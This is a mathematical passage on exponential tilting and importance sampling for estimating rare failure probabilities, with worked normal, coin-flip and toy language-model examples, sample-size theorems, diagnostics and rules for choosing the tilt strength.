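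Van Campenhout and Cover (1981), in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, prove this in two steps. First, tilting every die multiplies the probability of a run by a factor that depends only on its total. Runs with the same total therefore keep their relative probabilities, so conditioning on the total gives the same result before and after the tilt. Second, once the tilt gives each die a mean of 4.5, an average of 4.5 is typical, so learning that it occurred gives almost no information about any one die. Yu gives a version for averages at or above a threshold, as in a failure event, following a more general theorem that Csiszár proved in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). Choi and Glynn find the same limit in importance sampling, where the weighted distribution of the individual terms, given a rare average, approaches the tilt whichever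 proposal generated them.

The normal example shows how close the match can be. Suppose the score is the sum of 25 independent standard normal terms divided by 5, which is also standard normal, and failure means that the terms average at least 1. Among failures, a single term has mean 1.04 and variance 0.96. Under the tilt with β = 5, it has mean 1 and variance 1. These two distributions are only about 0.001 nats apart. The joint distributions of all 25 terms, however, are 1.63 nats apart, partly because half of the tilted sets are not failures.

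The relative difference between the two divergences shrinks with more terms. For 100 terms and the same required average of 1, the threshold is 10. The divergence is then 53.2 nats for conditioning and 50 for the tilt, a difference of 6%, compared with 17% for 25 terms. Yu proves the general result, a form of Cramér's theorem: as the number of terms grows, ln(1/p) divided by the number of terms approaches the least divergence per term that gives the required average.

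The principle has exceptions. Cauchy-distributed terms have tails so heavy that they have no mean, and Van Campenhout and Cover show that when there are many such terms, conditioning on any finite average has almost no effect on a single one. The principle can also fail when the terms have different distributions. *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (2025) considers normal terms whose variances add up to a finite total. Conditioning on their sum changes the variance of the first term however many others there are, but tilting a normal variable never changes its variance. Successive tokens in a text are not independent, so for language models these theorems motivate tilting but do not guarantee that it will approximate conditioning.

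### The same optimum in reward training

Developers often train a language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the original model. Dividing the variational principle's trade-off by β gives the objective of this training:

E_Q[S] − (1/β) KL(Q∥P)

The division does not change which Q is best, so training with reward S and penalty coefficient 1/β would ideally produce P_β. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, identify this penalised reward as the objective behind reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation. Dymetman instead writes β for the penalty coefficient, so a small β in that notation means a strong tilt.

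The identity from the proof also implies that the objective under a trained model Q is below its maximum by exactly KL(Q∥P_β)/β. Training a restricted family of models therefore amounts to finding the member with the smallest KL(Q∥P_β). That member may still be far from P_β, which is a problem for trained proposals.

For modest tilt strengths, researchers can approximate the optimum without any training by reweighting samples. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test that took 8,192 sampled responses to each prompt, weighted them by the exponential of β times the reward, and computed the resulting mean reward and divergence. The divergence from equal weights is largest when all the weight falls on one response, where it equals ln 8,192, or about 9 nats, so a pool of this size could not represent the 12.5-nat tilt of the normal example.

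The tilt is optimal only for the score it uses, so errors in that score can make the outputs worse. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a simple case in which an automated judge overrates a rare group of bad outputs. Suppose one in a thousand outputs is bad, and the judge scores bad outputs 1 when their true value is −1, but correctly scores good outputs 0. On ordinary samples the judge looks accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.004. Training on the judge's scores multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^β, so at β ≈ 6.9 half of the ideal trained model's outputs are bad.

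## Importance weights and the second moment of the estimate

The importance weight of a sample from the tilted distribution is P(x)/P_β(x). Since P_β(x) = P(x) exp(βS(x) − ψ(β)), the factor P(x) cancels:

w(x) = exp(ψ(β) − βS(x))

A sample's weight depends only on its score and falls by a factor of e^β for each additional point. In the normal example with β = 5, ψ(β) is 12.5, so a sample with a score of 2.5 has weight 1. A score of 5 gives a weight of exp(−12.5), or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, and a score of 6 gives about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

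### The largest weight on a failure

Every failure scores at least a, so for β ≥ 0 no failure has a weight above exp(ψ(β) − βa). The mean of w·1_F under P_β is p, and it cannot exceed this largest weight times the probability of drawing a failure:

p ≤ P_β(F) exp(ψ(β) − βa) ≤ exp(ψ(β) − βa)

The right-hand side is the Chernoff bound on p, which Ramos derives in this way. At β = 5 the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is about 13 times the true p and matches the limit from the divergence argument in the previous section. Half of the tilted samples do not fail, which accounts for a factor of 2 in this gap. The remaining factor of 6.5 comes from failures that overshoot the threshold and so have weights well below the maximum.

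The overshoot can matter more than that. For an exponential score with rate 1 and a threshold of 20, Ramos compares a Chernoff bound of 1.12 × 10⁻⁷ with a true probability of 2.06 × 10⁻⁹, a ratio of 54. The overshoot accounts for a factor of 20, and tilted samples below the threshold account for a factor of only 2.7, although Ramos attributes a significant part of the gap to them.

### Large weights outside the failure event

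Non-failures can have very large weights. At β = 5, a sample that scores 0 has a weight of about 268,000, and the mean square of the weights over all samples is e²⁵, or 7.2 × 10¹⁰. The weights of non-failures don't affect the estimate, which counts only failures.

The argument assumes that we can compute the weights exactly, which requires knowing ψ(β) for the tilt. When ψ(β) is unknown, a common substitute is to divide the summed weights of the failures by the summed weights of all the samples, so the weights of the non-failures also affect the estimate. Its relative variance at β = 5 would be about 7.2 × 10¹⁰ by the variance formula in the lecture notes *Importance sampling*, roughly 20,000 times that of plain sampling. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that the mean square of all the weights determines the sample size this kind of estimate needs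 to be accurate for every bounded quantity.

### The second moment

The relative variance is the mean square of w·1_F, divided by p², minus 1. This mean square, or second moment, simplifies because one of its two factors of w turns P_β back into P:

Σ P_β(x) w(x)² 1_F(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) 1_F(x) = E_P[w; F]

Here E_P[w; F] is the mean weight under P, counting only failures. It equals p times the average weight of a failure drawn from P, so dividing by p² gives

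relative second moment = (average weight of a failure drawn from P) / p

Plain sampling gives every sample a weight of 1, so its relative second moment is 1/p. The tilt therefore does better than plain sampling exactly when failures drawn from P have an average weight below 1. The smallest possible relative second moment is 1, which the ideal proposal attains.

When the same score defines failure and guides the tilt, the largest weight on a failure limits the average:

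E_P[w; F] ≤ p · exp(ψ(β) − βa)

relative second moment ≤ exp(ψ(β) − βa) / p

The last expression is the Chernoff bound divided by p. If the Chernoff bound is close to p, the tilt must be efficient. In the normal example this ratio is 13, so the relative variance is at most 12.

The exact value is smaller. Completing the square as before gives E_P[w; F] = exp(β²) P(S ≥ a + β). For a = β = 5, this is e²⁵ times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 10, or about 5.5 × 10⁻¹³. Dividing by p² gives 6.7, so the relative variance is 6.7 − 1 = 5.7. Estimating p with a 10% relative error therefore requires about 5.7/0.1² = 570 samples, compared with 350 million for plain sampling.

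The Chernoff bound can be loose even when the tilt is good, because the average weight may be far below the largest. By Jensen's inequality, the relative second moment is also at least exp(KL(Q*∥P_β)), where Q* is again the ideal proposal. At β = 5 that divergence was 1.63 nats, so the relative second moment was between 5.1 and the Chernoff bound of 13.

Ramos's simulation with a threshold of 10 and β = 10 agrees with the formula. The exact relative second moment is 12.7, so the standard error for a million samples should be 0.34% of the estimate. Ramos reports 2.6 × 10⁻²⁶, which is also 0.34% of the estimate.

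### How the second moment grows as failures become rarer

Doubling the threshold from 5 to 10, and β with it, raises the relative second moment from 6.7 to 12.7, while 1/p rises from 3.5 million to 1.3 × 10²³. For a large threshold a, the relative second moment is about 1.25a. The number of samples needed for a given relative error therefore grows roughly in proportion to a with the tilt, but like exp(a²/2) with plain sampling.

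Choi and Glynn describe the usual standard for such comparisons, logarithmic efficiency. An unbiased estimator's second moment is at least p², so the logarithm of the second moment divided by the logarithm of p is at most 2. The estimator is logarithmically efficient if this ratio approaches 2 as failures become rarer. In the normal example, the ratio is 1.87 for a threshold of 5 and 1.95 for 10, compared with 1 for plain sampling at any threshold.

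*Efficient large deviation estimation based on importance sampling* (Guyader and Touchette, 2020) treats the same case, in which the average of n standard normal terms must reach 1. Setting n = 25 gives the normal example, and n = 100 gives Ramos's. The failure probability shrinks like exp(−n/2), and the second moment under the tilt shrinks like exp(−n), the fastest possible rate.

This works because the score alone determines a sample's weight under the tilt. Any other proposal that gives the score the same distribution must have the same average weight at each score, because that average is the probability of the score under P divided by its probability under the proposal. If samples with the same score have different weights, the mean square of those weights is higher. The tilt therefore has the lowest second moment of all proposals with its score distribution. Guyader and Touchette prove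 that a proposal can have some such variation and still be logarithmically efficient, and they construct efficient proposals that are not tilts.

### Too few failures or the wrong failures

The second moment gives the size of the error but not its cause. The variance formula from Yang and colleagues given earlier separates the scarcity of failures from uneven coverage, and it follows from the second moment. With r again the probability of failure under the proposal Q, P(x) = p P(x|F) and Q(x) = r Q(x|F) on the failure event, so

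w(x)/p = (1/r) · P(x|F)/Q(x|F)

Over failures drawn from Q, the ratio P(x|F)/Q(x|F) has mean 1. Write χ² for its variance (this is the chi-squared divergence, called C earlier). Its mean square is then 1 + χ². A sample is a failure with probability r, so the relative second moment is r(1 + χ²)/r², or (1 + χ²)/r. Subtracting 1 gives

relative variance = (1 − r)/r + χ²/r

The first term would remain even if the proposal drew failures in exactly their natural proportions. For the tilt with β = 5, r is 0.5 and this term is 1. The other 4.7 comes from unevenness, for which χ² is about 2.3.

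The unevenness arises because the tilt keeps favouring higher scores after the threshold. The table divides the failures of the normal example by score.

| Score | Share of failures under P | Share of failures under the tilt | Share of the second moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5.2 | 65% | 16% | 87% |
| 5.2 to 5.5 | 28% | 22% | 12% |
| 5.5 to 6 | 6.3% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Above 6 | 0.3% | 32% | 0.003% |

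Nearly a third of the failures sampled under the tilt score above 6, though such scores contribute almost nothing to p. Only a sixth score just above 5, where most of p lies. These failures have the largest weights in F, so chance variation in their number causes most of the error. The bound on the weights keeps this error tolerable, because even at the threshold the tilt gives failures a share only 6.5 times smaller than their natural one.

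### Failures that score low on a proxy

If we tilt by a proxy score, the weight is still exp(ψ(β) − βS), with S now the proxy score, and the formula for the second moment still holds. But the bound fails, because a failure can have a proxy score below a. We could replace a with the lowest proxy score of any failure, but the resulting bound is useless if that score is low.

Suppose failure means that a true score T is at least 5, and we tilt by a proxy S. Under P, let S and T be jointly normal with correlation ρ, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The second moment is then exp(β²) P(T ≥ 5 + ρβ), which gives the following results at β = 5.

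| Correlation of proxy and true score | Probability of failure under the proposal | Relative second moment | Samples for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 570 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 920 | 92,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 99,000 | 9.9 million |
| 0.7 | 0.067 | 8.3 million | 830 million |
| Plain sampling | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 million | 350 million |

With a correlation of 0.7, one tilted sample in 15 is a failure, but the estimate still needs more samples than plain Monte Carlo. About 6% of the failures drawn from P have a proxy score below 2.5, so their weights exceed 1, and some are large enough to bring the average weight over all failures drawn from P to 2.4. A weaker tilt would need far fewer samples.

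Yang and colleagues ask for a proxy with high recall, meaning that it scores the whole failure event highly, and regard high precision, meaning that few non-failures score highly, as optional. In the normal example, a small loss of recall increases the relative second moment far more than a large loss of precision. If only one in ten samples is a failure at every score of 5 or more, the relative second moment rises tenfold, from 6.7 to 67. If instead 99.9% of failures still score 5 or more but the other 0.1% score near 0, each of these low-scoring failures has a weight of about 268,000, and the relative second moment is about 9 × 10⁸, or 270 times that of plain sampling.

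A real run would almost certainly miss the low-scoring failures, which occur about once in 10¹⁵ tilted samples, so its estimate would typically be 0.1% too low. If half of all failures scored near 0, the estimate would typically be half of p.

### Weights for generated text

The probability of a generated text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so the weight is a product as well, with one factor for each generated token:

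w(x) = Π P(token | preceding text) / Q(token | preceding text)

Yang and colleagues note that a longer fixed prompt adds no factors, because the proposal generates only the output. If Q is itself a language model, we can compute every factor directly and do not need ψ(β).

In a toy model, each token is harsh with probability 0.1 and mild with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The score is the number of harsh tokens, and a text of 20 tokens fails if at least 10 are harsh. The probability of failure, p, is then about 7.2 × 10⁻⁶. Tilting with β = ln 9 ≈ 2.2 makes each token harsh with probability 0.5. Each harsh token contributes a factor of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 to the weight, and each mild one a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. A text with ten of each has weight 0.2¹⁰ × 1.8¹⁰ = 0.36¹⁰, or about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is the largest weight any failure can have. The relative second moment is 4.7, so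 370 samples are enough for a 10% error.

The same cancellation happens when tokens depend on one another. Let h be the mean of exp(βS) under P, given the text so far. The exact tilt multiplies the probability of each next token by the value of h after that token, divided by the value before it. In the product of the weights, each intermediate value of h appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, which leaves exp(ψ(β))/exp(βS(x)). This expression doesn't contain the number of tokens, so the weight of a long text can be moderate even though it is a product of hundreds of factors.

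A proposal that only approximates the tilt, such as a trained model, loses this protection. Suppose that every token in the toy model also comes in two equally common spellings that do not affect the score, and that the proposal chooses between them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Each token then contributes an extra factor of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 or 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 to the weight. These factors have mean 1 under the proposal, but their mean square is 0.6 × 0.83² + 0.4 × 1.25², which is about 1.042. The spellings are independent of failure, so each token multiplies the second moment by 1.042. The second moment rises by a factor of 2.3 over 20 tokens, about 3,500 over 200 tokens, and about 730 million over 500 tokens, although the proposal produces failures exactly as often as before.

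## How many samples are needed and how a bad estimate can look good

The figure of 570 samples for the normal example comes from the variance, which averages the squared error over all possible runs. A few runs with enormous errors can dominate that average even if nearly every run is accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, instead ask how many samples bring the estimate close to the truth with high probability. For a rare event, their answer is roughly

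N ≈ exp(KL(Q*∥Q))

where Q is the proposal and Q* is P conditioned on failure. Choi and Glynn reach the same count for averages of many independent terms.

For a tilt, the ratio Q*(x)/P_β(x) is w(x)/p for every failure x. Averaging its logarithm over failures drawn from P gives

KL(Q*∥P_β) = ln(1/p) + ψ(β) − β E_P[S | F]

In the normal example with β = 5, this is the 1.63 nats found earlier, so the count is exp(1.63), or about 5 samples. With β = 0 only ln(1/p) remains, so plain sampling needs 1/p, or 3.5 million. An estimate starts to become informative at around these counts, but a precise one takes many more samples. For example, an estimate from five tilted samples has a relative standard error of 107%.

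### What the theorem guarantees

Let L be the divergence KL(Q*∥Q), and let R = ln(w/p) for a failure drawn from P, so that R has mean L. Write p̂ for the estimate. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that with N = exp(L + t) samples, for t ≥ 0,

mean of |p̂/p − 1| ≤ exp(−t/4) + 2√Pr(R > L + t/2)

and that with only N = exp(L − t) samples, for any δ between 0 and 1,

Pr(p̂ ≥ (1 − δ)p) ≤ exp(−t/2) + Pr(R ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ)

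The first term on each right-hand side shrinks as N moves away from exp(L). The second, a fluctuation term, depends on how often R differs from its mean by more than t/2. If R rarely strays far from its mean, the estimate goes from useless to accurate over a fairly narrow range of ln N, but if R varies widely, the theorem gives little information about sample sizes near exp(L).

In the normal example, R has a standard deviation of 0.9 nats. No failure scores below 5, so R cannot exceed its mean by more than 0.93, and the upper fluctuation term vanishes once t reaches 1.87. Reducing exp(−t/4) to 0.1 requires t = 9.2, or about 51,000 samples. That is 90 times the variance-based count, which is the better guide here. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to find the tightest bounds, and their theorem is more useful when the variance is misleading.

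### When the two counts disagree

The relative second moment equals 1 + χ², where χ² is now the chi-squared divergence of Q* from the whole proposal. This moment is never smaller than exp(KL), and the table compares it with exp(KL) in the normal example. The last two rows use the proxy from the previous section, under which some failures score 0 and the rest score 5 or more.

| Proposal | exp(KL) | Relative second moment |
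|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.5 million | 3.5 million |
| Tilt, β = 3 | 55 | 61 |
| Tilt, β = 5 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Tilt, β = 10 | 540,000 | 1.2 million |
| Tilt, β = 5, with 0.1% of failures scoring 0 | 5.2 | 9 × 10⁸ |
| Tilt, β = 5, with half of failures scoring 0 | 2.2 million | 5 × 10¹¹ |

The variance count and the KL count are close when the same score defines failure and guides the tilt, but they differ by a factor of more than 100 million when one failure in a thousand scores 0. A typical run misses these failures and is off by only 0.1%, but the variance also includes the huge error of the very rare run that finds one. For this reason, Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but not necessary, since it can be infinite while errors are small with overwhelming probability. The fluctuation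 term is more conservative than the KL count because it stays at 2√0.001, or about 6%, until the sample is large enough to cover the low-scoring failures.

When half the failures score 0, neither count describes a typical run. R is about 1.6 for one half and 27.6 for the other, so its mean of 14.6 is far from both values. The estimate settles on p/2 after a few hundred samples and stays there until about 2 trillion, when the first failure that scores 0 is likely to appear.

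Sanz-Alonso also gives a simple reason why reweighting cannot make up for too small a sample. If N weights add up to 1, their KL divergence from equal weights is at most ln N and their chi-squared divergence is at most N − 1, with both maxima reached when one sample has all the weight. N weighted samples cannot represent a target whose divergence from the proposal exceeds the corresponding limit.

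### A corrected example with coin flips

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate their theorem with 100 flips of a fair coin, where the rare event is 90 or more heads. Their proposal distribution is 100 flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, which is the fair-coin distribution tilted by the number of heads with β = ln 9. Their 2015 preprint and the published article both give incorrect values for the event's probability (0.676 × 10⁻⁴⁵) and the required sample size (1.723 × 10²⁸).

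Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.27 × 10³⁰ possible sequences, about 1.94 × 10¹³ have at least 90 heads, so the probability is 1.53 × 10⁻¹⁷. Those sequences have 90.12 heads on average, and the log normaliser is 100 ln 5, or 160.94. The formula for the divergence then gives

38.72 + 160.94 − 2.197 × 90.12 ≈ 1.65 nats

and exp(1.65) is about 5.2. The variance leads to a similar conclusion. The relative second moment is 6.1, so 510 samples give a 10% error. Far from needing an "impossible sample size", as the article puts it, the problem is about as easy as the normal example.

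The sample size is wrong because an exponent has the wrong sign where the proof applies Stirling's approximation, though this error does not affect the theorem. As printed, the formula gives about 10⁻¹⁵ for the number of sequences with exactly 90 heads, which is really 1.7 × 10¹³. With the sign corrected, the terms proportional to the number of flips cancel when the proposal's probability of heads is 0.9. The remaining divergence grows like half the logarithm of the number of flips, so the required sample size grows like the square root of the number of flips. For any other probability of heads, the divergence still grows in proportion to the number of flips, so the article's conclusion that 0.9 is asymptotically the best choice still holds.

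### When the normaliser is unknown

All of these counts assume exact weights. A Markov chain can sample from a tilt without computing ψ(β), but the weights are then known only up to the factor exp(ψ(β)). An error of 0.1 in ψ changes the estimate of p by about 10%. Dividing by the sum of the weights, as described earlier, gives the self-normalised estimate:

p̂ = Σ w 1_F / Σ w

Its denominator includes the low-scoring samples, so the second moment of all the weights now matters:

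E_{P_β}[w²] = exp(2ψ(β)) E_{P_β}[exp(−2βS)] = exp(ψ(β) + ψ(−β))

because one factor of exp(−βS) undoes the tilt and the other averages to M(−β) under P. At β = 5 this is e²⁵, the 7.2 × 10¹⁰ mentioned earlier.

In a run of 10,000 samples from that tilt, the lowest score is usually about 1.2, yet 88% of P lies below 1.2. Because the samples miss most of P, the average weight, which is the denominator of the self-normalised estimate, usually falls well short of its true mean of 1, and the estimate of p comes out several times too high. Getting the denominator right to within 10% requires scores down to about −1.3, which occur once in 6 billion tilted samples. Plain sampling needs only 350 million samples to estimate p with a 10% error.

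Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem for self-normalised estimates uses KL(P∥P_β), which is 12.5 nats here and corresponds to exp(12.5), or about 268,000, samples. However, the log-weight has a standard deviation of 5 nats under P, and allowing for two standard deviations above the mean raises the number of samples to exp(22.5), which is again about 6 billion.

Sanz-Alonso and Wang give a criterion based on χ²(P∥P_β). For any quantity between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalised estimate is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. As the two distributions move apart, this error stays small if N grows faster than (1 + χ²) raised to a power slightly above 1. If N grows only as fast as a power slightly below 1, then under a condition on how much the weights vary, the estimate of some bounded quantity has a large error almost every time. These are absolute errors, which are a poor standard for rare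 events because an estimate of zero can look accurate. In the normal example, zero is within 3 × 10⁻⁷ of the true p.

The better approach is to estimate ψ in stages. For two tilt strengths β₁ < β₂,

M(β₂)/M(β₁) = mean of exp((β₂ − β₁)S) under P_β₁

For a normal score, one term of this average has relative variance exp((β₂ − β₁)²) − 1. Going from β = 0 to β = 5 in one step gives a relative variance of 7.2 × 10¹⁰, so estimating M(5) to within a 10% error takes about 7 trillion samples. Five steps of size 1 have a relative variance of 1.72 each, or about 8.6 in total, so the same accuracy takes about 860 samples per step, or 4,300 altogether.

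Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a more general version. The sample size needed to estimate a normaliser at one strength from samples at another is about the exponential of the divergence between the two tilted distributions, again with a fluctuation term. In the normal example, that divergence is half the squared difference in strength, so it is 0.5 nats for a unit step and 12.5 nats for the single jump of five units. Taking unit steps requires being able to sample at every intermediate strength. Multistate reweighting, which pools those samples, builds on the same idea.

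### Why the usual diagnostics can look healthy

People who run importance sampling usually judge an estimate by its empirical variance, which they compute from the same samples, or by its effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

This equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single sample has all the weight. Sanz-Alonso and Wang note that it is approximately N/(1 + χ²). We can compute it over all the samples or over the failures alone. For the normal example with β = 5, the value over all the samples tends to e⁻²⁵N, even though the estimate with exact weights is good. The value over the failures alone tends to 30% of the number of failures, which is a fairer description of the estimate.

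Both diagnostics use only the weights in the sample, so they cannot detect a large weight that was never drawn. In the three-output model, where p is 0.001, the lopsided proposal gives the more common failure a weight of 0.0018 and the rarer one a weight of 100, but it draws the rarer one only once in a million samples. The table shows two possible outcomes of a run of 100,000 samples.

| | No rarer failure drawn | One rarer failure drawn |
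|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 90% | 9% |
| Estimate of p | 0.0009 | 0.0019 |
| Relative standard error, from the sample | 0.3% | 53% |
| Effective sample size of about 50,000 failures | about 50,000 | 3.6 |

In nine runs out of ten, the diagnostics take their best possible values, yet the estimate is 35 reported standard errors from the true probability. The runs with poor diagnostics are the ones that sampled the failure the others missed, so discarding them as unstable makes the bias permanent.

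Choi and Glynn explain that the variance estimate is less reliable than the estimate of p because each failure contributes its weight to the mean but its squared weight to the second moment. A larger share of the second moment therefore comes from the thinly sampled part of the failure event. A sample can be large enough to estimate the mean and still too small to estimate the variance, so someone who stops sampling when the empirical variance looks small may stop too early.

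Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance ε, there is a sample size N, depending only on ε, at which the empirical variance falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε, whatever the target and proposal. The number of samples actually required can be arbitrarily large, so this stopping rule must sometimes end sampling far too soon. Their bound on N is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, so the theorem establishes the limitation in principle but gives no practical sample sizes.

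They also give a numerical example with realistic sizes, reweighting 100 fair coin flips to represent a coin with heads probability 0.7. The estimated standard deviation stayed small throughout a run of up to a million samples, but comparison with the known answer showed that the estimate was less accurate than this suggested.

As an alternative, they propose the expected share of the total weight that belongs to the largest single weight, with a threshold such as 0.01. A large share is a warning, because they prove that the share must be small once the estimate is accurate. But a small share does not guarantee an accurate estimate. In their counterexample, the proposal is uniform over a large number of points and the target puts about half its mass on one of them. Until the sample hits that point, all the weights are equal, so the largest share can be small even though the sample has missed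 about half the target's mass. Sanz-Alonso suggests replacing the sum of squares with a KL divergence between the observed weights and equal weights, but this measure fails in the same way.

Yang and colleagues demonstrate the problem for χ² in a small discrete example. Their proposal concentrates on one side of the failure event and neglects the other. Most batches contained no samples from the neglected side, so their estimates of χ² fell far below the true value. The estimate is least reliable when coverage is worst, because the proposal seldom draws the outputs that contribute most to χ². In the same batches, estimates of the reverse divergence, from the proposal's failures to the natural ones, were close to its true value. However, this divergence can be small even when a region is missing, as with the lopsided proposal discussed earlier.

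An overly strong tilt is easier to detect. At β = 10 in the normal example, the estimate is typically a few hundred times too low, even though the run looks successful because virtually every sample is a failure. With 10,000 samples, the lowest score is usually about 6.2, while 93% of natural failures score below 5.5. Choi and Glynn describe this as estimating the probability of a smaller event, made up of the failures that the sample is large enough to reach. Here the effective sample size does reveal the problem, since it is usually between 1 and 3. A tilt that is too weak fails more obviously. With β = 2 and 100 samples, 87% of runs contain no failures and return zero.

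Relative mean squared error can also make comparisons between methods misleading, because the squared relative error of an underestimate is at most 1, however bad the estimate is, while that of an estimate ten times p is 81. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the event with the worst estimates, which were scattered and mostly too low, showed the largest improvement over plain sampling on this measure. They instead report the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(p̂/p)| over repeated runs, which measures the error in factors of ten, and they treat an estimate of zero as an infinite error.

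### Checks that use outside information

The weights in a sample carry no information about regions the sample missed, so a useful check needs outside information. The strongest check is to test the method on an event whose probability is known. Yang and colleagues used events such as "this token appears somewhere in the output". For each ordinary sample, they could add up the token's probability at every position up to and including its first appearance, and the expected value of that sum is exactly p. About a million ordinary samples gave a reference value for an event of probability 4 × 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 0.74%. Counting occurrences would have taken 4.6 trillion samples to reach the same precision. A method that fails such a test is unlikely to do better on a failure whose probability nobody can verify. Passing is weaker evidence, because a harmful answer can take many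 more forms than a single token can.

A second proposal, built differently, can expose a gap in the first. In the three-output model, the balanced proposal gives 0.001 with a standard error of 0.5% from 100,000 samples, which is inconsistent with the lopsided proposal's 0.0009. Even a single failure found by other means, such as manual testing, is useful if we can compute its weight under the proposal. The rarer failure's weight of 100, compared with 0.0018 for the others, would reveal the gap even if the lopsided proposal had not yet drawn it. Repeating the same proposal is much less informative, since nine runs in ten would give the same wrong answer. Markov chains can agree for the same reason. Yang and colleagues found that chains could pass the Gelman–Rubin test, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, without ever producing the event.

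Estimates from several tilt strengths should also agree within their errors. In the normal example, β = 4, 5 and 6 all give accurate estimates from a few thousand samples, while β = 10 gives one far too low. Checking the trend with sample size may also help, because in the limit Choi and Glynn study, an estimate from too small a sample starts low and rises towards the true value as the sample grows. Neither comparison can reveal failures that every tilt of the same score makes very unlikely to be sampled, such as those at the opposite end of the score's range. When half the failures score 0 on the proxy, tilts of 4, 5 and 6 all give p/2, and the estimate stays there as the sample grows from thousands to billions.

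## Choosing the tilt strength

Once the score is fixed, only the tilt strength β remains to be set. The usual choice makes the mean tilted score equal to the failure threshold:

ψ′(β) = a

In the normal example this gives β = 5. The rule minimises exp(ψ(β) − βa), which caps the importance weights of failures and also limits the second moment of the estimate. The exponent has derivative ψ′(β) − a and is convex because ψ″(β) is a variance, so the cap has a single minimum where the tilted mean equals a. Fuh, Teng and Wang (2013) derive the rule this way in *Efficient Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulation with Applications* and note that it becomes more accurate as a increases.

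A solution exists when a lies between the mean score under P and the highest mean that tilting can reach. If only the top grade on a bounded scale counts as failure, the tilted mean approaches a as β grows but never reaches it. The cap then keeps falling towards p, so in theory a stronger tilt is always better.

### Solving for β

Because the tilted mean rises with β, bisection always works. Start with one strength whose mean is below a and another whose mean is above it, test the midpoint, and keep the half that still contains the answer. Newton's method uses the variance as well:

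new β = β + (a − ψ′(β)) / ψ″(β)

We can estimate both quantities by drawing samples at the current β and computing the mean and variance of their scores. If the score is normally distributed, a single step using the exact mean and variance gives the desired β from any starting point.

Newton's method can fail for other scores. In the toy text model from earlier, each of 20 tokens is harsh with probability 0.1, and failure occurs at 10 harsh tokens. At β = 0 the mean is 2 and the variance is 1.8, so the first step goes to β ≈ 4.4, where the mean is 18.1. The next steps go to −0.2, 5.4 and −7.0, and the swings keep growing. Starting from β = 2 instead, a single step gives 2.199, close to the exact answer of ln 9 ≈ 2.197. A few rounds of bisection before switching to Newton's method avoid the problem.

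The tilt strength only needs to be approximately right. In the normal example, an error of half a unit in either direction raises the relative variance from 5.7 to at most 7.0.

### Minimising the variance or the divergence

Mean matching minimises an upper bound on the second moment. To minimise the second moment itself, differentiate the mean of exp(ψ(β) − βS) over failures and set the result to zero:

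ψ′(β) = E_P[S exp(−βS); F] / E_P[exp(−βS); F]

The right side is the mean score of failures drawn from P, weighted by exp(−βS), which gives more weight to those just above the threshold. Fuh and colleagues point out that this mean is also the mean failure score under the opposite tilt, P_−β, and prove that the solution is unique under mild conditions.

The cross-entropy rule instead minimises KL(Q*∥P_β), the divergence that sets the approximate sample size in the previous section. That divergence depends on β only through ψ(β) − βE_P[S | F], so the minimum is at

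ψ′(β) = E_P[S | F]

This rule chooses the tilt strength so that the mean score under the tilted model equals the mean score of failures under the original model. Choi and Glynn describe the cross-entropy method as an iterative search for the proposal with the smallest divergence from the ideal one, and connect this aim to their own result on sample size.

All three rules therefore set a target for the tilted mean. When the same score guides the tilt and defines failure, the threshold is the lowest of the three targets and the ordinary mean score among failures is the highest. The differences between the targets are negligible in the normal example.

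| Rule | Tilt strength β | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Match the mean to the threshold | 5.00 | 5.68 |
| Minimise the second moment | 5.10 | 5.65 |
| Cross-entropy | 5.19 | 5.67 |

The choice matters slightly more for less rare events. At p = 0.1, the threshold is 1.28 and the variance-minimising strength is 1.58. Using 1.58 instead of 1.28 as the strength lowers the relative variance from 1.68 to 1.56. Fuh and colleagues report that, for normal scores, their variance-minimising tilt reduces variance compared with plain sampling by a factor of 5.8 at p = 0.1 and about 2,400 at p = 0.0001.

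For an exponential score with rate 1, the three rules have exact solutions. With a threshold of a = 20, they give β = 0.9500, 0.9512 and 0.9524. The middle value comes from the formula (√(1 + a²) − 1)/a. Fuh and colleagues give this formula for a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom, but that variable has mean 2, and the formula is correct only for the exponential with mean 1.

Mean matching is easier to apply because it needs no failures, whereas the other two rules require an average over failures, which a pilot run at a nearby tilt can supply. For the cross-entropy rule, the sum of wS over the sampled failures divided by the sum of w over the same failures estimates this average. The unknown constant exp(ψ(β)) cancels in the ratio, so the weights need only be known up to a common factor.

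The variance-minimising β appears on both sides of its equation, so finding it takes iteration. The recursion that Fuh and colleagues print computes the tilted mean at the current β and then solves for a β whose weighted failure mean equals it. In the normal example, starting from β = 5, this requires a weighted failure mean of exactly 5, which no β can give because every failure scores at least 5. Reversing the roles fixes this, so that each round computes the weighted failure mean at the current β and then solves for the β whose tilted mean equals it. Two rounds from β = 5 give 5.098 and then 5.097.

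### Strengths for a proxy score

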